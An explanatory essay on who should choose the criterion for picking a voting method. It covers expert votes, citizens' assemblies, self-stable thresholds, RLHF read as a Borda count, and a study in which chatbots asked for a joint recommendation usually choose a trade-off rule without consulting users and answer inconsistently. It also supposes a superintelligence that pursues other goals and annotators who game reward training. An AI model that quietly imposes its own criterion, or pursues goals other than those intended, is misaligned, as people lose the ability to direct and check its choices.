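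*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* appeals to the fact that, among unbiased estimates, the most repeatable is also the most accurate. Instead of requiring methods to be unbiased, the researchers allow only those that treat all voters alike and all options alike. This rules out absurd but perfectly repeatable methods, such as always electing the candidate whose name comes first in the alphabet. It does not rule out errors that voters share.

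Suppose a large crowd votes on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes. If the crowd is split at random, both halves will also say yes, so majority rule gives a repeatable answer that is wrong. In the simulations, the most repeatable method was also the most accurate partly because the voters' errors were independent and tended to cancel out.

Repeatability also depends on which voters are in the sample. Two random halves of the Swiss voters of 1959, all of them men, would both have rejected women's suffrage, but their agreement would not show what women wanted.

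There is still good reason to want repeatable results, even if nobody thinks there is a right winner. If two random halves of an electorate would elect different people, the winner may depend on which voters happened to be ill on polling day, and losing candidates could reasonably complain.

But some people want a method that can elect a different winner when it is run again. Suppose 60% of a large electorate prefer A and 40% prefer B. In a random sample of 1,001 voters, A will almost certainly have a majority, so majority rule will nearly always elect the same winner from two samples. An alternative is to draw one ballot at random and elect the candidate it names. Two such draws elect A both times with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and B both times with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the winner is the same only 52% of the time.

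A supporter of the lottery would call this its main advantage, because a lasting minority could expect to win 40% of the time instead of never. Anyone who judges the methods by repeatability will reject the lottery for giving the minority a chance, whether or not the minority deserves one.

### What someone has to choose first

Aggregation by Consistency can only pick from a given list of methods, so the organisers can use the list to protect properties they care about. For example, if every method on the list elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so does the procedure. But if the list contains no lotteries, the procedure can't choose one, however good the case for it.

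Aggregation by Consistency can lack a property even if every method on the list has it. Under most familiar methods, for example, a candidate can't lose by moving up on some ballots. This may not be true of Aggregation by Consistency, because moving a candidate up can change which method is the most repeatable, and the new method may place that candidate lower. The researchers found that this rarely happened in practice. They also acknowledge that their tests treat the ballots as fixed, although voters might change their ballots if they knew that the ballots would help determine the method.

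Someone also has to choose how to measure disagreement, and that choice can change the winner. Suppose the organisers of the 55-voter election permit only plurality and the Borda count, and split the voters into two groups by flipping coins. If they compare whole rankings, plurality's two results disagree on about 3.5 of the ten pairs of candidates on average, and the Borda count's on about 2.0. By this measure, they should use the Borda count, which elects D.

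But the organisers need only one winner, so they might prefer to ask how often both groups elect the same option outright. Plurality elects A in both groups about 54% of the time. The Borda count elects D in both less than 10% of the time. D leads E by only two points overall, so it can lead in both groups only if it is exactly one point ahead in each. By this measure they should use plurality, even though most voters rank A last. E, the Condorcet winner, would do even worse than D, because it beats D by a single vote and so can never beat D in both groups.

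## Who should choose the criterion?

In the 55-voter election, the organisers could end up with plurality or the Borda count, depending on how they measured repeatability. Whoever makes a choice like this has some power over who wins. They have more power when the criteria people care about favour different methods more often.

### When one method does better on every criterion

If one voting method does at least as well as another on every criterion that anyone defends, and better on at least one, people can call it better without agreeing on which criterion to use. This dominance argument would let a majoritarian and someone who wants to maximise satisfaction reject the same method for different reasons.

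Instant runoff comes close to dominating plurality. It elected the Condorcet winner more often in the simulations by Chamberlin and Cohen and by Merrill, and its VSE was higher in Quinn's. In the German surveys, it was better at electing the politician with the highest total rating and at resisting strategic voting. It also can't elect an option that loses to every other option head to head, as A does on the 55 ballots, because the winner has to beat another option in the final round.

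But plurality does better by some other standards. Moving a candidate up on a ballot can make that candidate lose under instant runoff, but never under plurality. Suppose six voters rank the options ABC, five CAB, four BCA and two BAC. Instant runoff eliminates C, and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the two BAC voters move A to the top, B has only four first choices and is eliminated instead, and C beats A by 9 to 8. Plurality is also easier to count, and it is the most accurate method if voters have some ability to spot the right option but none to rank the others.

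A defender of any voting method could always find a criterion on which no other method beats it. For plurality, one such criterion is electing the option with the most first choices. An argument that one voting method dominates another therefore works only after someone has decided which criteria are worth defending.

When no method dominates, one could try to weigh the criteria against each other. In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan compare majority rule, plurality and the Borda count by how far each is expected to erode the principle it violates. That principle is either majority rule itself or recognition of how strongly people feel. They rank plurality first, majority rule second and the Borda count third. But this requires setting the relative weight of the two principles, and someone who cares far more about one of them could reject the result.

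The choice matters less if the methods usually elect the same person. Before the 2012 French presidential election, Blais, Laslier and colleagues invited people to vote online for the real candidates under four methods (*Citizens' preferences about voting rules*, 2015). They weighted the votes of 8,044 eligible participants to match the official first-round result. François Hollande won under plurality, a top-two runoff, instant runoff and approval voting. This fits Regenwetter's finding that methods often agree in real elections. Even after weighting, though, the sample leaned left, with 56% choosing Hollande in the runoff, compared with 52% of actual voters.

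The methods agreed much less about the other candidates. François Bayrou, a centrist, won only 9% of the official first-round vote, but 41% of the online voters approved of him. In a closer election, a difference this large could easily change the winner.

### Experts

The obvious people to ask are those who study voting methods. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) describes a 2010 workshop in Normandy where 22 specialists voted on the best method for electing the mayor of their town. Participants listed 18 methods, and each voter approved as many as they liked.

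| Method | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Approval voting | 15 |
| Instant runoff | 10 |
| Copeland | 9 |
| Kemeny | 8 |
| Top-two runoff | 6 |
| Coombs | 6 |
| Simpson (maximin) | 5 |
| Majority Judgment | 5 |
| Borda count | 4 |
| Black | 3 |
| Score voting | 2 |
| Nanson (the Borda count with eliminations) | 2 |
| Three less familiar methods | 1 each |
| Plurality and two less familiar methods | 0 |

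About half of the participants later explained their votes. Dan Felsenthal thinks that a Condorcet winner must be elected and that nobody can compare satisfaction between people. He ranked Kemeny's method first, plurality 14th, approval voting 16th and score voting last. Laslier thinks an option that 49% of people strongly prefer is better than one that 51% slightly prefer, and ranked score voting first, approval voting second and plurality last. More research is unlikely to make them agree, because both already know how the methods work and they disagree about what an election should achieve.

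Felsenthal (2010) calls instant runoff "highly paradoxical", but ten of the 22 experts approved it. Several participants cared most about whether voters would understand the method. Nicholas Miller thought even plurality works perfectly well in most American general elections, because they have only two serious candidates.

The experts also had to choose a method for their own vote. William Zwicker suggested approval voting and was surprised when nobody objected. Approval voting then won, and William Gehrlein pointed out that it was the clear winner "when voting is done by Approval Voting". Nicolaus Tideman would not have recommended using approval voting to decide which method is best.

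The lack of support for plurality is still some evidence against it, since experts with opposing criteria all preferred another method. But they preferred different methods, and Felsenthal would choose plurality over the one that won.

### Voters

Voters are directly affected by the choice of method, but they may favour whichever one helps their side. After trying all four methods, the French participants said which they liked most. Of the 5,154 whose answers the researchers analysed, 41% chose instant runoff, 27% approval voting, 24% the official top-two runoff and 8% plurality. Supporters of Hollande or Nicolas Sarkozy, the two candidates with a real chance under the official method, were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to prefer it.

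This looks like self-interest, though supporters of big parties may also be happier with the political system in general. Blais and colleagues found that values probably mattered too. Right-wing voters were about ten points more likely than others to prefer a method in which each voter names only one candidate.

Laboratory experiments can separate self-interest from other motives by assigning people to sides at random. In *Choosing the rules*, the economist Matthias Weber (2020) asked participants to choose voting systems for an assembly in which groups of different sizes each have one representative. Those who knew which group they would be in mostly chose systems that favoured it.

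*Choosing Voting Systems behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Weber, 2014), an earlier version of the study, gives an example with groups of 17, 15, 7, 5 and 5 people. Members of one of the smallest groups would get the result they wanted 53%, 59% or 66% of the time, depending on the system. When choosing between two of these systems, they tended to pick the one with the higher percentage. Members of the largest group mostly rejected the system that was best for the smallest.

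### A citizens' assembly in British Columbia

A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people time to study the question before answering it. British Columbia elected its legislature by plurality in single-member districts. In 1996 the party with the most votes lost the election, and in 2001 the Liberals won 77 of 79 seats with about 58% of the vote. The Liberal government then set up an assembly to decide whether the province should change its method.

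The organisers invited people drawn at random from the list of voters. From those willing to take part, they drew one man and one woman for each of the 79 districts, and they later added two Indigenous members. The 160 members learned about electoral systems in early 2004, then held public hearings around the province and spent the autumn deliberating. They decided that proportional results, local representation and choice for voters mattered most. They voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several representatives, roughly in proportion to voters' support.

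The government held a referendum in May 2005. To pass, the proposal needed 60% of the vote across the province and a majority in 60% of the districts. It won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7% of the total vote, so the province kept plurality voting. In 2001, the Liberals had won nearly every seat with almost the same share of the vote. In a second referendum in 2009, support for the proposal fell to 39%.

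A study of this assembly and similar ones in Ontario and the Netherlands, summarised by Blais and colleagues, found that members chose according to the democratic principles they thought most important, and that party loyalty seemed to have no effect. This is good evidence that ordinary people can choose a criterion on its merits. But Ontario's assembly recommended a different system, one that combines district representatives with party lists, so careful deliberation by randomly chosen citizens doesn't always lead to the same method. Ontario's proposal also failed in a referendum, so the assemblies' work didn't persuade enough of the voters who hadn't taken part.

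### Founders who don't know their future position

Another way to limit self-interest is to choose the method before anyone knows whom it will help. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this argument in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Someone who chooses a method for many future decisions can't know how often they will lose, so they have a selfish reason to want a method that works reasonably well for everyone. People with different interests may therefore be able to agree on one.

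Buchanan and Tullock thought that founders would weigh two costs. If a proposal needs more votes to pass, other people are less likely to impose something harmful, but it takes more time and bargaining to agree on anything. Suppose the ten members of a club estimate these yearly costs per person:

| Votes needed | Harmful decisions | Bargaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | €40 | €5 | €45 |
| 8 | €15 | €20 | €35 |
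| 10 | €0 | €80 | €80 |

They should require eight votes. With other costs they might choose six, and they might want different thresholds for different kinds of decision. If they ignored bargaining costs and cared equally about passing changes they favor and blocking changes they oppose, majority rule would serve them best on average, because it satisfies the larger side every time.

But founders who don't know their future position can still disagree about how much risk to accept. In the earlier example, three voters rated X at 10, 10 and 1, and all three rated Z at 5. A founder who might turn out to be any of them could choose X for its average of 7, or Z to avoid ending up with 1.

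They can also have different values. *Choosing an Electoral Rule* (Bol, Blais and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 252 people voted under plurality and approval voting and earned money according to who won. Average winnings were about the same under both methods, but approval voting usually spread them more evenly. Participants then chose a method for another election without knowing what position they would have in it. Approval voting got 62% of the choices, and people with more egalitarian views were more likely to choose it. When participants did know their position, approval voting still got 60%, and the effect of self-interest was not statistically significant.

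Weber also asked some participants to choose before they knew which group they would join, so they had no side to favour. They mostly gave large groups more power than the best-known theory recommends. Under that theory, a representative's voting power should be proportional to the square root of the group's size, so a group four times as large gets twice the power. In a letter to EU governments, 47 scholars had called for this rule.

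Real founders are rarely this uncertain. A party that expects to remain one of the two largest already knows that plurality voting will probably suit it.

### Voting on how to vote

A group that votes on its voting method needs a method for that vote, then a method for choosing that method, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock noticed this regress, but *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) says they sidestepped it by concentrating on unanimous consent.

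Suppose the 55 voters have to choose between the five methods that elect A, B, C, D and E, and care only about who wins. The 18 voters who like A best will rank plurality first, because it elects A, and the Borda count second, because it elects D, their second choice. Every voter ranks the methods in the same order as the options they elect, so the new ballots are a copy of the old ones. If the group uses plurality to choose a method, plurality will win, and the same is true of the other four methods. A further vote on how to choose the method would produce the same ballots again.

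All five methods choose themselves in this election, so that result doesn't favor any of them. A stricter test is whether a method chooses itself whatever the ballots and rival methods are. In *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, Koray (2000) showed that among methods that treat all options alike and elect any option that everyone ranks first, only dictatorships pass this test.

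The 55 ballots show how familiar methods fail. A plurality vote between plurality and the Borda count chooses the Borda count, because 37 voters prefer the Borda winner, D, to the plurality winner, A. A Borda vote between the Borda count and a Condorcet method chooses the Condorcet method, because 28 voters prefer the Condorcet winner, E, to D. Condorcet methods fail when there is a cycle. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB and the method elects A, two of them would prefer a method that elects C. A dictatorship passes because the dictator always gets their favourite option and so has no reason to replace it.

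Koray's result shows that the test is too strict, not that only dictatorships are reasonable. Koray and Slinko (2001) found in *On consistent social choice functions* that non-dictatorial methods can pass if the test includes only certain rivals, but then somebody has to choose the rivals.

The regress may also matter less in practice. A project report in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, considers large groups of voters who care only about which option wins. They have three options and three methods: plurality, the Borda count and veto, which elects the option with the fewest last places. The regress resolves about 98% of the time, because the methods eventually lead to the same result. Here too, someone has to choose the short list of methods.

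In their experiment, Bol and colleagues avoided needing one voting method to choose another by picking a participant at random and using the method that person had chosen. This gave everyone an equal chance to decide and no reason to misstate which method they preferred. But a group willing to choose its method at random might wonder why it shouldn't choose the winner at random too.

### Methods that can survive their own rules

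Barbera and Jackson set an easier test than Koray's. A method only has to stay in place under its own rules, rather than win a vote against every rival. They study votes between the status quo and a change, where methods differ only in their threshold, the number of votes a change needs. A threshold is self-stable if no other threshold would get enough votes to replace it under the existing one.

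In one of their examples, six of ten voters are reformers, who each support a typical change with probability 99%. The other four are conservatives, who each support it with probability 1%. If exactly three people support a change, they are almost certainly reformers, so each reformer has a slightly less than even chance of being one of them. If four people support it, the chance is nearly two in three. A reformer therefore wants a change to pass with four votes but not with three. By similar reasoning, the conservatives want a threshold of eight.

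Majority rule, which needs six votes, is not self-stable here, because the six reformers can lower the threshold to four. The four conservatives then have enough votes to raise it again. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable. The six reformers are too few to lower either threshold, and the four conservatives are too few to raise seven to eight.

Some groups have no self-stable threshold. Suppose three of five voters support a typical change with probability 1/2, a fourth with probability 3/8 and a fifth with probability 3/16. The first three prefer a threshold of two, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. If the threshold is four, the first four voters can lower it to three, and then the first three can lower it to two. The last two voters can then raise it back to three, and the first three can lower it again.

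Many constitutions avoid this problem by requiring more votes to change the method than to make ordinary decisions. In California, by contrast, local school bonds once needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority of the state's voters could change that requirement. In 2000 they lowered it to 55% with 53.4% in favour, too few to pass a bond under either threshold.

Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule is always stable if changing it requires unanimity. They note that their work explains which methods can last, not which are better. A terrible method can last forever if one person can block any change. Their model also takes the list of voters as given, so it doesn't address disputes like the one over Swiss women's suffrage. And because it covers only votes between two options, it can't be used to choose between methods like instant runoff and the Borda count.

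### What gives anyone the right to choose?

Experts can claim the right to choose the criterion because, without their knowledge, a town might adopt a method with faults that nobody had explained to the voters. But Felsenthal and Laslier both have this knowledge, and they can't use it to determine which of their criteria is right. Even if they could, knowing the right answer wouldn't give them the right to impose it, just as a doctor who knows what you should eat can't order you to eat it. Estlund calls confusing expertise with authority the expert/boss fallacy.

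Antoinette Baujard, another expert at the workshop, saw the task differently. Baujard would ideally favour score voting, but approved only approval voting, believing that a town's voting method should suit its citizens and be one they can understand.

The people who will live with the results have a better claim than the experts to choose the criterion, but it can be hard to say who those people are. A city's choice of mayor affects commuters who live elsewhere, and a pension law affects people who haven't been born. The KAKEN report makes a similar point about conflicts between present and future generations. Goodin has pointed out that who is affected also depends on what the voters decide, which in turn depends on who can vote.

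Letting the governing party choose the criterion alone would be unfair. A fair choice could be made by a vote in which everyone counts equally or, as in British Columbia, by an assembly whose members are drawn at random. But fairness to voters doesn't determine which criterion to choose, since all five methods used on the 55 ballots count voters equally.

Since none of these grounds settles the matter, people should be able to challenge the choice and change it later. New Zealanders voted in 1993 to replace plurality with a proportional system. After seeing it at work, they voted in 2011 to keep it. But if a method is too easy to change, those in power may change it to stay in power. A group could guard against this by committing in advance to a procedure such as Aggregation by Consistency, though someone would have to choose that procedure too.

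The most defensible arrangement probably divides the work. Experts, or an AI that knows as much, can explain what each criterion would mean for the kinds of elections a town holds. A randomly chosen assembly can then choose a criterion and propose a method before anyone knows who the candidates will be. Voters can accept or reject the proposal, and reconsider it after a few elections.

Even then, someone has to set the threshold for the referendum. A high threshold stops the method from changing with every small shift in opinion, but it favours whatever method is already in use. British Columbia kept plurality in 2005 with the support of 42% of voters. A simple majority is easier to defend when a referendum offers only two methods, because it treats supporters of both alike.

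## What happens when an AI chooses the criterion?

AI developers combine the judgments of many people when they train chatbots. Their procedures amount to voting methods, and each one builds in a criterion that the chatbot's users had no part in choosing. Chatbots also choose a criterion themselves when two people with different tastes ask for a joint recommendation.

### Training as an election

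Developers teach a chatbot what makes a good answer partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b:

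P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Here r is an answer's score and exp is the exponential function. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance. If one scores a point higher, its chance is 73%.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF assumes a single true reward function behind everyone's judgments, so annotators differ only through random error. This is a noise model, which makes sense if the annotators are checking a calculation, but less so if they are judging whether an answer about immigration is fair.

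When annotators want different things, the formula still produces scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that these scores rank the answers by Borda count, which here means by the number of comparisons each answer wins. The best-fitting scores make each answer's expected number of wins equal its actual number, and a higher score means more expected wins, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by wins. The proof assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often and that each answer can have any score.

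Suppose the options on the 55 ballots are five answers to a question, and all 55 voters compare every pair. D wins 136 of its 220 comparisons and E wins 134, so D gets the highest score, but it is only about 0.03 above E's. The last stage of training can turn this small lead into a large difference in how often the chatbot gives each answer. In theory, it multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by exp(β × the difference in their scores), where β measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. If β is 100 and the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before this stage, it ends up giving D more than 20 times as often as E, although 28 of the 55 voters prefer E to D.

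Small changes in the procedure can change the winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, reports that many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict. This turns the Borda count into Copeland's method, and E gets the highest score because it wins all four of its contests. Nash learning from human feedback, a newer approach, trains the chatbot to give answers that do well head-to-head against any alternative, without using scores. In the method's pure form, the chatbot would always give answer E. If the votes formed a cycle, as with the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, it would give each answer a third of the time.

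E can also win under the original procedure if the list contains a near-copy of B. Suppose every voter ranks the copy right next to B. D then gains 29 points and E gains 33, so E leads 167 to 165, though no voter has changed their mind. Chatbots often produce many rewordings of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues note that the number of copies may depend more on how the developers sampled the answers than on what people prefer.

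### The values built into the scores

According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over those that a narrower majority prefers, and it ranks polarising answers lower. On the 55 ballots, A gets the lowest score because 37 voters rank it last. The Borda count is a reasonable way to choose answers for a chatbot that everyone uses. Critics object that it rewards blandness, since an answer that nobody minds can beat one that many people love.

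The scores also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, while the poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can treat a wide range as a sign that people may disagree.

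The kind of question annotators answer can rule out some criteria in advance. If each person makes only one comparison, a population in which nobody cares which answer wins can produce the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. An egalitarian might want to treat the two cases differently but couldn't tell them apart. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough under suitable conditions. A developer who asks for only one therefore makes an egalitarian criterion harder to use, perhaps without noticing.

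Real reward models may not follow the Borda count exactly. A model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so fitting some comparisons well can make it fit others worse. Researchers have proved that a reward model can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, adds that scores can depart from the Borda count when annotators see some kinds of answers more often than others, or when different groups judge different pairs. Even the developers may therefore find it hard to say exactly which voting method produced a chatbot's habits.

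### When two people ask for one recommendation

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what chatbots do when they have to combine preferences themselves. In each case, two users had rated five options and wanted a joint recommendation. Du compared the option with the highest sum of ratings with the option whose lowest rating was highest. The study included this example:

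| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest sum and D has the highest minimum. But if each user's ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, D has the higher sum, 1.29 to 1.25.

Du used 1,000 sets of random ratings from 0 to 10 and 1,000 sets of real film ratings from the website MovieLens. In 600 of each, choosing by the sum of the ratings gave a different option from choosing by the minimum. Du gave every set to three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, with three versions of the instructions, for 18,000 responses in total. In one version, the user only asked for a recommendation. In another, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences and, if reasonable approaches led to different choices,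 to ask the user. In the third, the user let the model pick a reasonable approach and asked for a brief explanation.

The table covers the 1,200 sets in which the option with the highest sum was not the one with the highest minimum. The lower rows show how often the models picked the option with the highest sum, counting only the sets where they picked an option. Nearly all their other picks had the highest minimum.

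| | GPT | Claude | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Picked an option** | | | |
| Nobody named to choose the approach | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| User kept the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| User delegated the choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Picked the highest sum, random ratings** | | | |
| Nobody named | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Delegated | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| **Picked the highest sum, film ratings** | | | |
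| Nobody named | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Delegated | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

The models followed instructions about who should choose. When told to leave the choice to the user, they almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to pick one. Under the same instruction, they still usually recommended an option when it was both users' favourite (GPT every time, Claude 98.5% of the time and Qwen 82.8%), so they weren't just refusing to help. But without any instruction they nearly always made the choice without asking, and most people who want a restaurant recommendation won't think to say who should choose.

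The criterion was unpredictable when an AI chose it. In the example, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. The models could do the arithmetic, since they found the right option in all 1,500 trials in which Du told them which rule to apply. But no model consistently applied one rule of its own. When Du repeated an identical request, GPT changed its recommendation 8% of the time, Qwen 10% and Claude 20%. Describing the same options as restaurants or trips also changed some answers.

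Every case in the study involved two people, explicit ratings and a single reply, so it doesn't show what a model would do for a whole town or in a long negotiation. The film ratings came from people who weren't trying to choose a film together. Picking the option with the highest sum doesn't prove that a model added up the ratings, and other reasonable rules might have picked something else. The delegation instruction also asked for an explanation, which may have affected the choice. Du cautions that the percentages may not apply to later versions of the models. The exact percentages matter less to the main finding, which is that models that could all apply both rules perfectly still chose differently between them.

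### Could a superintelligence be the most accurate method?

A far more capable AI might seem to make these problems disappear. Technically Exists' *Superintelligence voting*, a short and possibly tongue-in-cheek blog post, proposes that voters write whatever they like on their ballots. An artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far smarter than people, then uses the ballots and everything else it knows to pick the best winner. The post offers a proof that no voting method can be more accurate:

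1. Suppose that some method X is more accurate than the superintelligence.
2. The superintelligence could use X to pick the winner.
3. Because it is so much smarter than people, it would realise that X is better and use it.
4. It would then be exactly as accurate as X, which contradicts the first step.

The proof contains no definition of accuracy. It implies that the superintelligence should elect D if accuracy means electing the option with the best average position on the 55 ballots, but E if accuracy means electing the Condorcet winner. Neither the argument nor a smarter AI helps anyone choose between these definitions.

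Even when the criterion is fixed, the AI has to know which method best meets it. If one of the five options is truly right, for example, the most accurate method depends on how voters make mistakes. An AI with the wrong model of those mistakes may choose a less accurate method. It would probably choose wrongly less often than people do, but the proof requires that it never choose wrongly.

The third step also assumes that the AI will try to be accurate. Du's models could apply both rules, but that ability didn't determine which one they used. A superintelligence could likewise identify X as more accurate but use something else because it has other goals. The post acknowledges part of this problem when it warns that building the system before solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals people intend, would probably be disastrous for humanity.

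An AI can copy a method's way of counting without getting the ballots that voters would have cast under that method. Suppose X is the Borda count, which asks the 55 voters to rank all five options and elects D. Under superintelligence voting, they can write anything, and many people would name only their favourite. If they all did, the AI couldn't work out Borda scores from the ballots alone, and the first choices would favour A. It could guess the missing preferences from other information, though it might guess wrong. It could also announce before the election that it will use X and ask for full rankings, but then voters would be using X and the AI would only be counting the ballots.

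A narrower version of the argument does work. Suppose people have fixed the criterion, and the AI sincerely aims at it, has the same information as any rival method and judges the probabilities correctly. No rival can do better on average, because the AI always picks the option with the highest expected score. Once somebody has defined "best", this is a good reason to let a capable and trustworthy AI look for the best method.

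### Would strategic voting disappear?

Technically Exists also says that voters would never have a reason to vote strategically, because the AI would see their true preferences even if they tried to deceive it. A theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) limits how far this can be true. It shows that every significant voting system without an element of chance is open to strategic voting.

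Gibbard's theorem covers any procedure in which the result depends on what people do, including systems that accept richer information than ranked ballots. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, quotes the definitions that give it this scope. A strategy is anything a person can do within the procedure, from ranking three names to writing an essay. A strategy is dominant if it serves a person's goals at least as well as any other, whatever everyone else does. A dictator is someone who can bring about any of the possible outcomes by their own choice. The theorem states that if a procedure has at least three possible outcomes and gives everyone a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences, then it has a dictator.

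Gibbard's proof uses Arrow's theorem. He takes a procedure that gives everyone a dominant strategy and builds a group ranking from it. To compare two options, he asks which one would win if everyone moved those two to the top of their lists. The resulting ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators, so there must be a dictator.

Suppose an AI reads the 55 voters' essays, works out how each voter ranks the options, and elects the Borda winner. If it believes what it reads, the two voters with the ranking ECDBA can still make E win instead of D by claiming they can't stand D.

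If the AI could see through every lie, those two voters would gain nothing by lying. This would escape the theorem, but only because nothing the voters chose to do, including how they filled in their ballots, would affect the result. If the AI relied instead on other information, such as what people post online, the two voters would have a reason to complain about D online all year, and Gibbard's theorem covers that too.

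An AI that overrules ballots also creates a new danger, because voters may be unable to correct its mistakes. If it wrongly decides that a voter is lying about D, it could treat their protest as another lie. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether people could abuse the power to "correct" human feedback by removing views they find inconvenient. The same worry applies when an AI replaces a voter's preferences with idealised ones.

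Using chance helps only a little. In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, Gibbard (1978) showed that if a procedure uses chance and always gives everyone a dominant strategy, it is a random mixture of rules under which either only one person can affect the result or only two options can win. Drawing one ballot at random is one such mixture, but it did badly on total satisfaction in the German surveys.

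RLHF faces the same problem, because annotators who know how developers will use their feedback can exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic annotator can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the annotator disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care about a feature of the AI's answers that matters to nobody.

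They also proved that if a training method never rewards annotators for dishonesty, in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of annotators. By Gibbard's theorem and a similar one by Mark Satterthwaite, such a method must either follow one annotator or choose between two fixed answers. That annotator might want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and both fixed answers might be nearly worthless. With 55 annotators, the method could achieve as little as 1/55 of the possible welfare.

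Extra assumptions can soften this result. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people who honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5, but the first person can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way, so lying doesn't help if that person only wants the group's rating to be as close as possible to 3. Kleine Buening and colleagues use medians in a training method that gives annotators little reason to lie, as long as the developers can adjust each relevant feature of the chatbot's behaviour separately.

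Gibbard's theorem shows that opportunities for strategic voting exist, but not that they are common. An AI could choose a method that is hard to manipulate, as Condorcet-Hare was in the German surveys. But Vlek lists ignorance among the things that stop people from manipulating elections, and voters with their own AI advisers would be less ignorant.

### Should an AI set the criterion?

The most obvious reason to let an AI choose the criterion is that it could know more about voting methods than any expert and simulate millions of elections like the ones a town holds. AI systems can already design useful methods for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which public projects to fund. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) reports that language models wrote rules that gave residents more total satisfaction than existing proportional rules and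 were about as fair. The rules also worked well in larger elections than those used to develop them. But the researchers had already decided how to measure satisfaction and fairness. As with Felsenthal and Laslier, more knowledge of this kind would not settle which criterion to use.

A moral realist could answer that there may be a fact about which criterion is right, and that a superintelligence would be better than people at finding it. That is possible, but if the AI said that equal power matters more than total satisfaction, people would have no independent way to tell whether it was right or just very persuasive. They could check its arguments and might change their minds, which would be a good reason to ask for its advice, but even then, being right would not by itself give it the authority to decide.

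An AI might also apply criteria more consistently than a council, which might switch criteria after seeing which one helps its own party. But Du's results give little support for trusting current models to do this unaided, since the models sometimes changed their recommendation when nothing else had changed. A written rule would be more reliable, and people can write one without letting an AI choose the criterion.

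An AI also doesn't belong to a political party or run for office, but the company that built it may care who wins, especially if the winner will regulate the company. Whoever picks the model has some power too. On the random ratings, a person who wanted the highest sum could expect to get it from Qwen 81% of the time and from Claude only 53%. An official who could try several models in private might keep the one that favoured the official's preferred candidate. Even an AI that nobody had tampered with would reflect the methods and annotators its developers used to train it.

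The AI could instead explain the options and leave the choice to people. Du's models could do this well when asked. But in the example, the user talking to the model rated C at 1 and D at 4, while the other user rated C at 9 and D at 4. If the model explains that the sum leads to C and the minimum leads to D, the first user will probably prefer the minimum. Asking one of two interested parties to choose the criterion is not obviously fairer than letting the AI choose it.

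The solution is to ask both people before they know which option each criterion favours. An AI advising a town could explain its criteria with invented elections, like the one with 55 ballots, before there are any candidates.

The AI could still steer people through the examples it chose or the criteria it left out. If it explained only the sum and the minimum, for instance, it would hide the product, which picks D in Du's example, and every criterion that ignores strength of feeling. Voters could reduce this risk by having several independent models and human experts check the list of criteria in public. Some risk would remain, but a biased explanation is easier to challenge than a decision the AI has already made.

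Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply the same principle to building AI systems. They argue that choosing training objectives can involve trade-offs between goals such as accuracy, safety, fairness and cost, and that the public should have a say in these trade-offs. They also want people to decide democratically how much weight each group's preferences get, for instance through a council advised by experts. Democratic decisions would be slower than letting developers choose, and most people will never want to vote on the details of a reward model. Public input seems most worthwhile for choices that affect many people and are hard to reverse.

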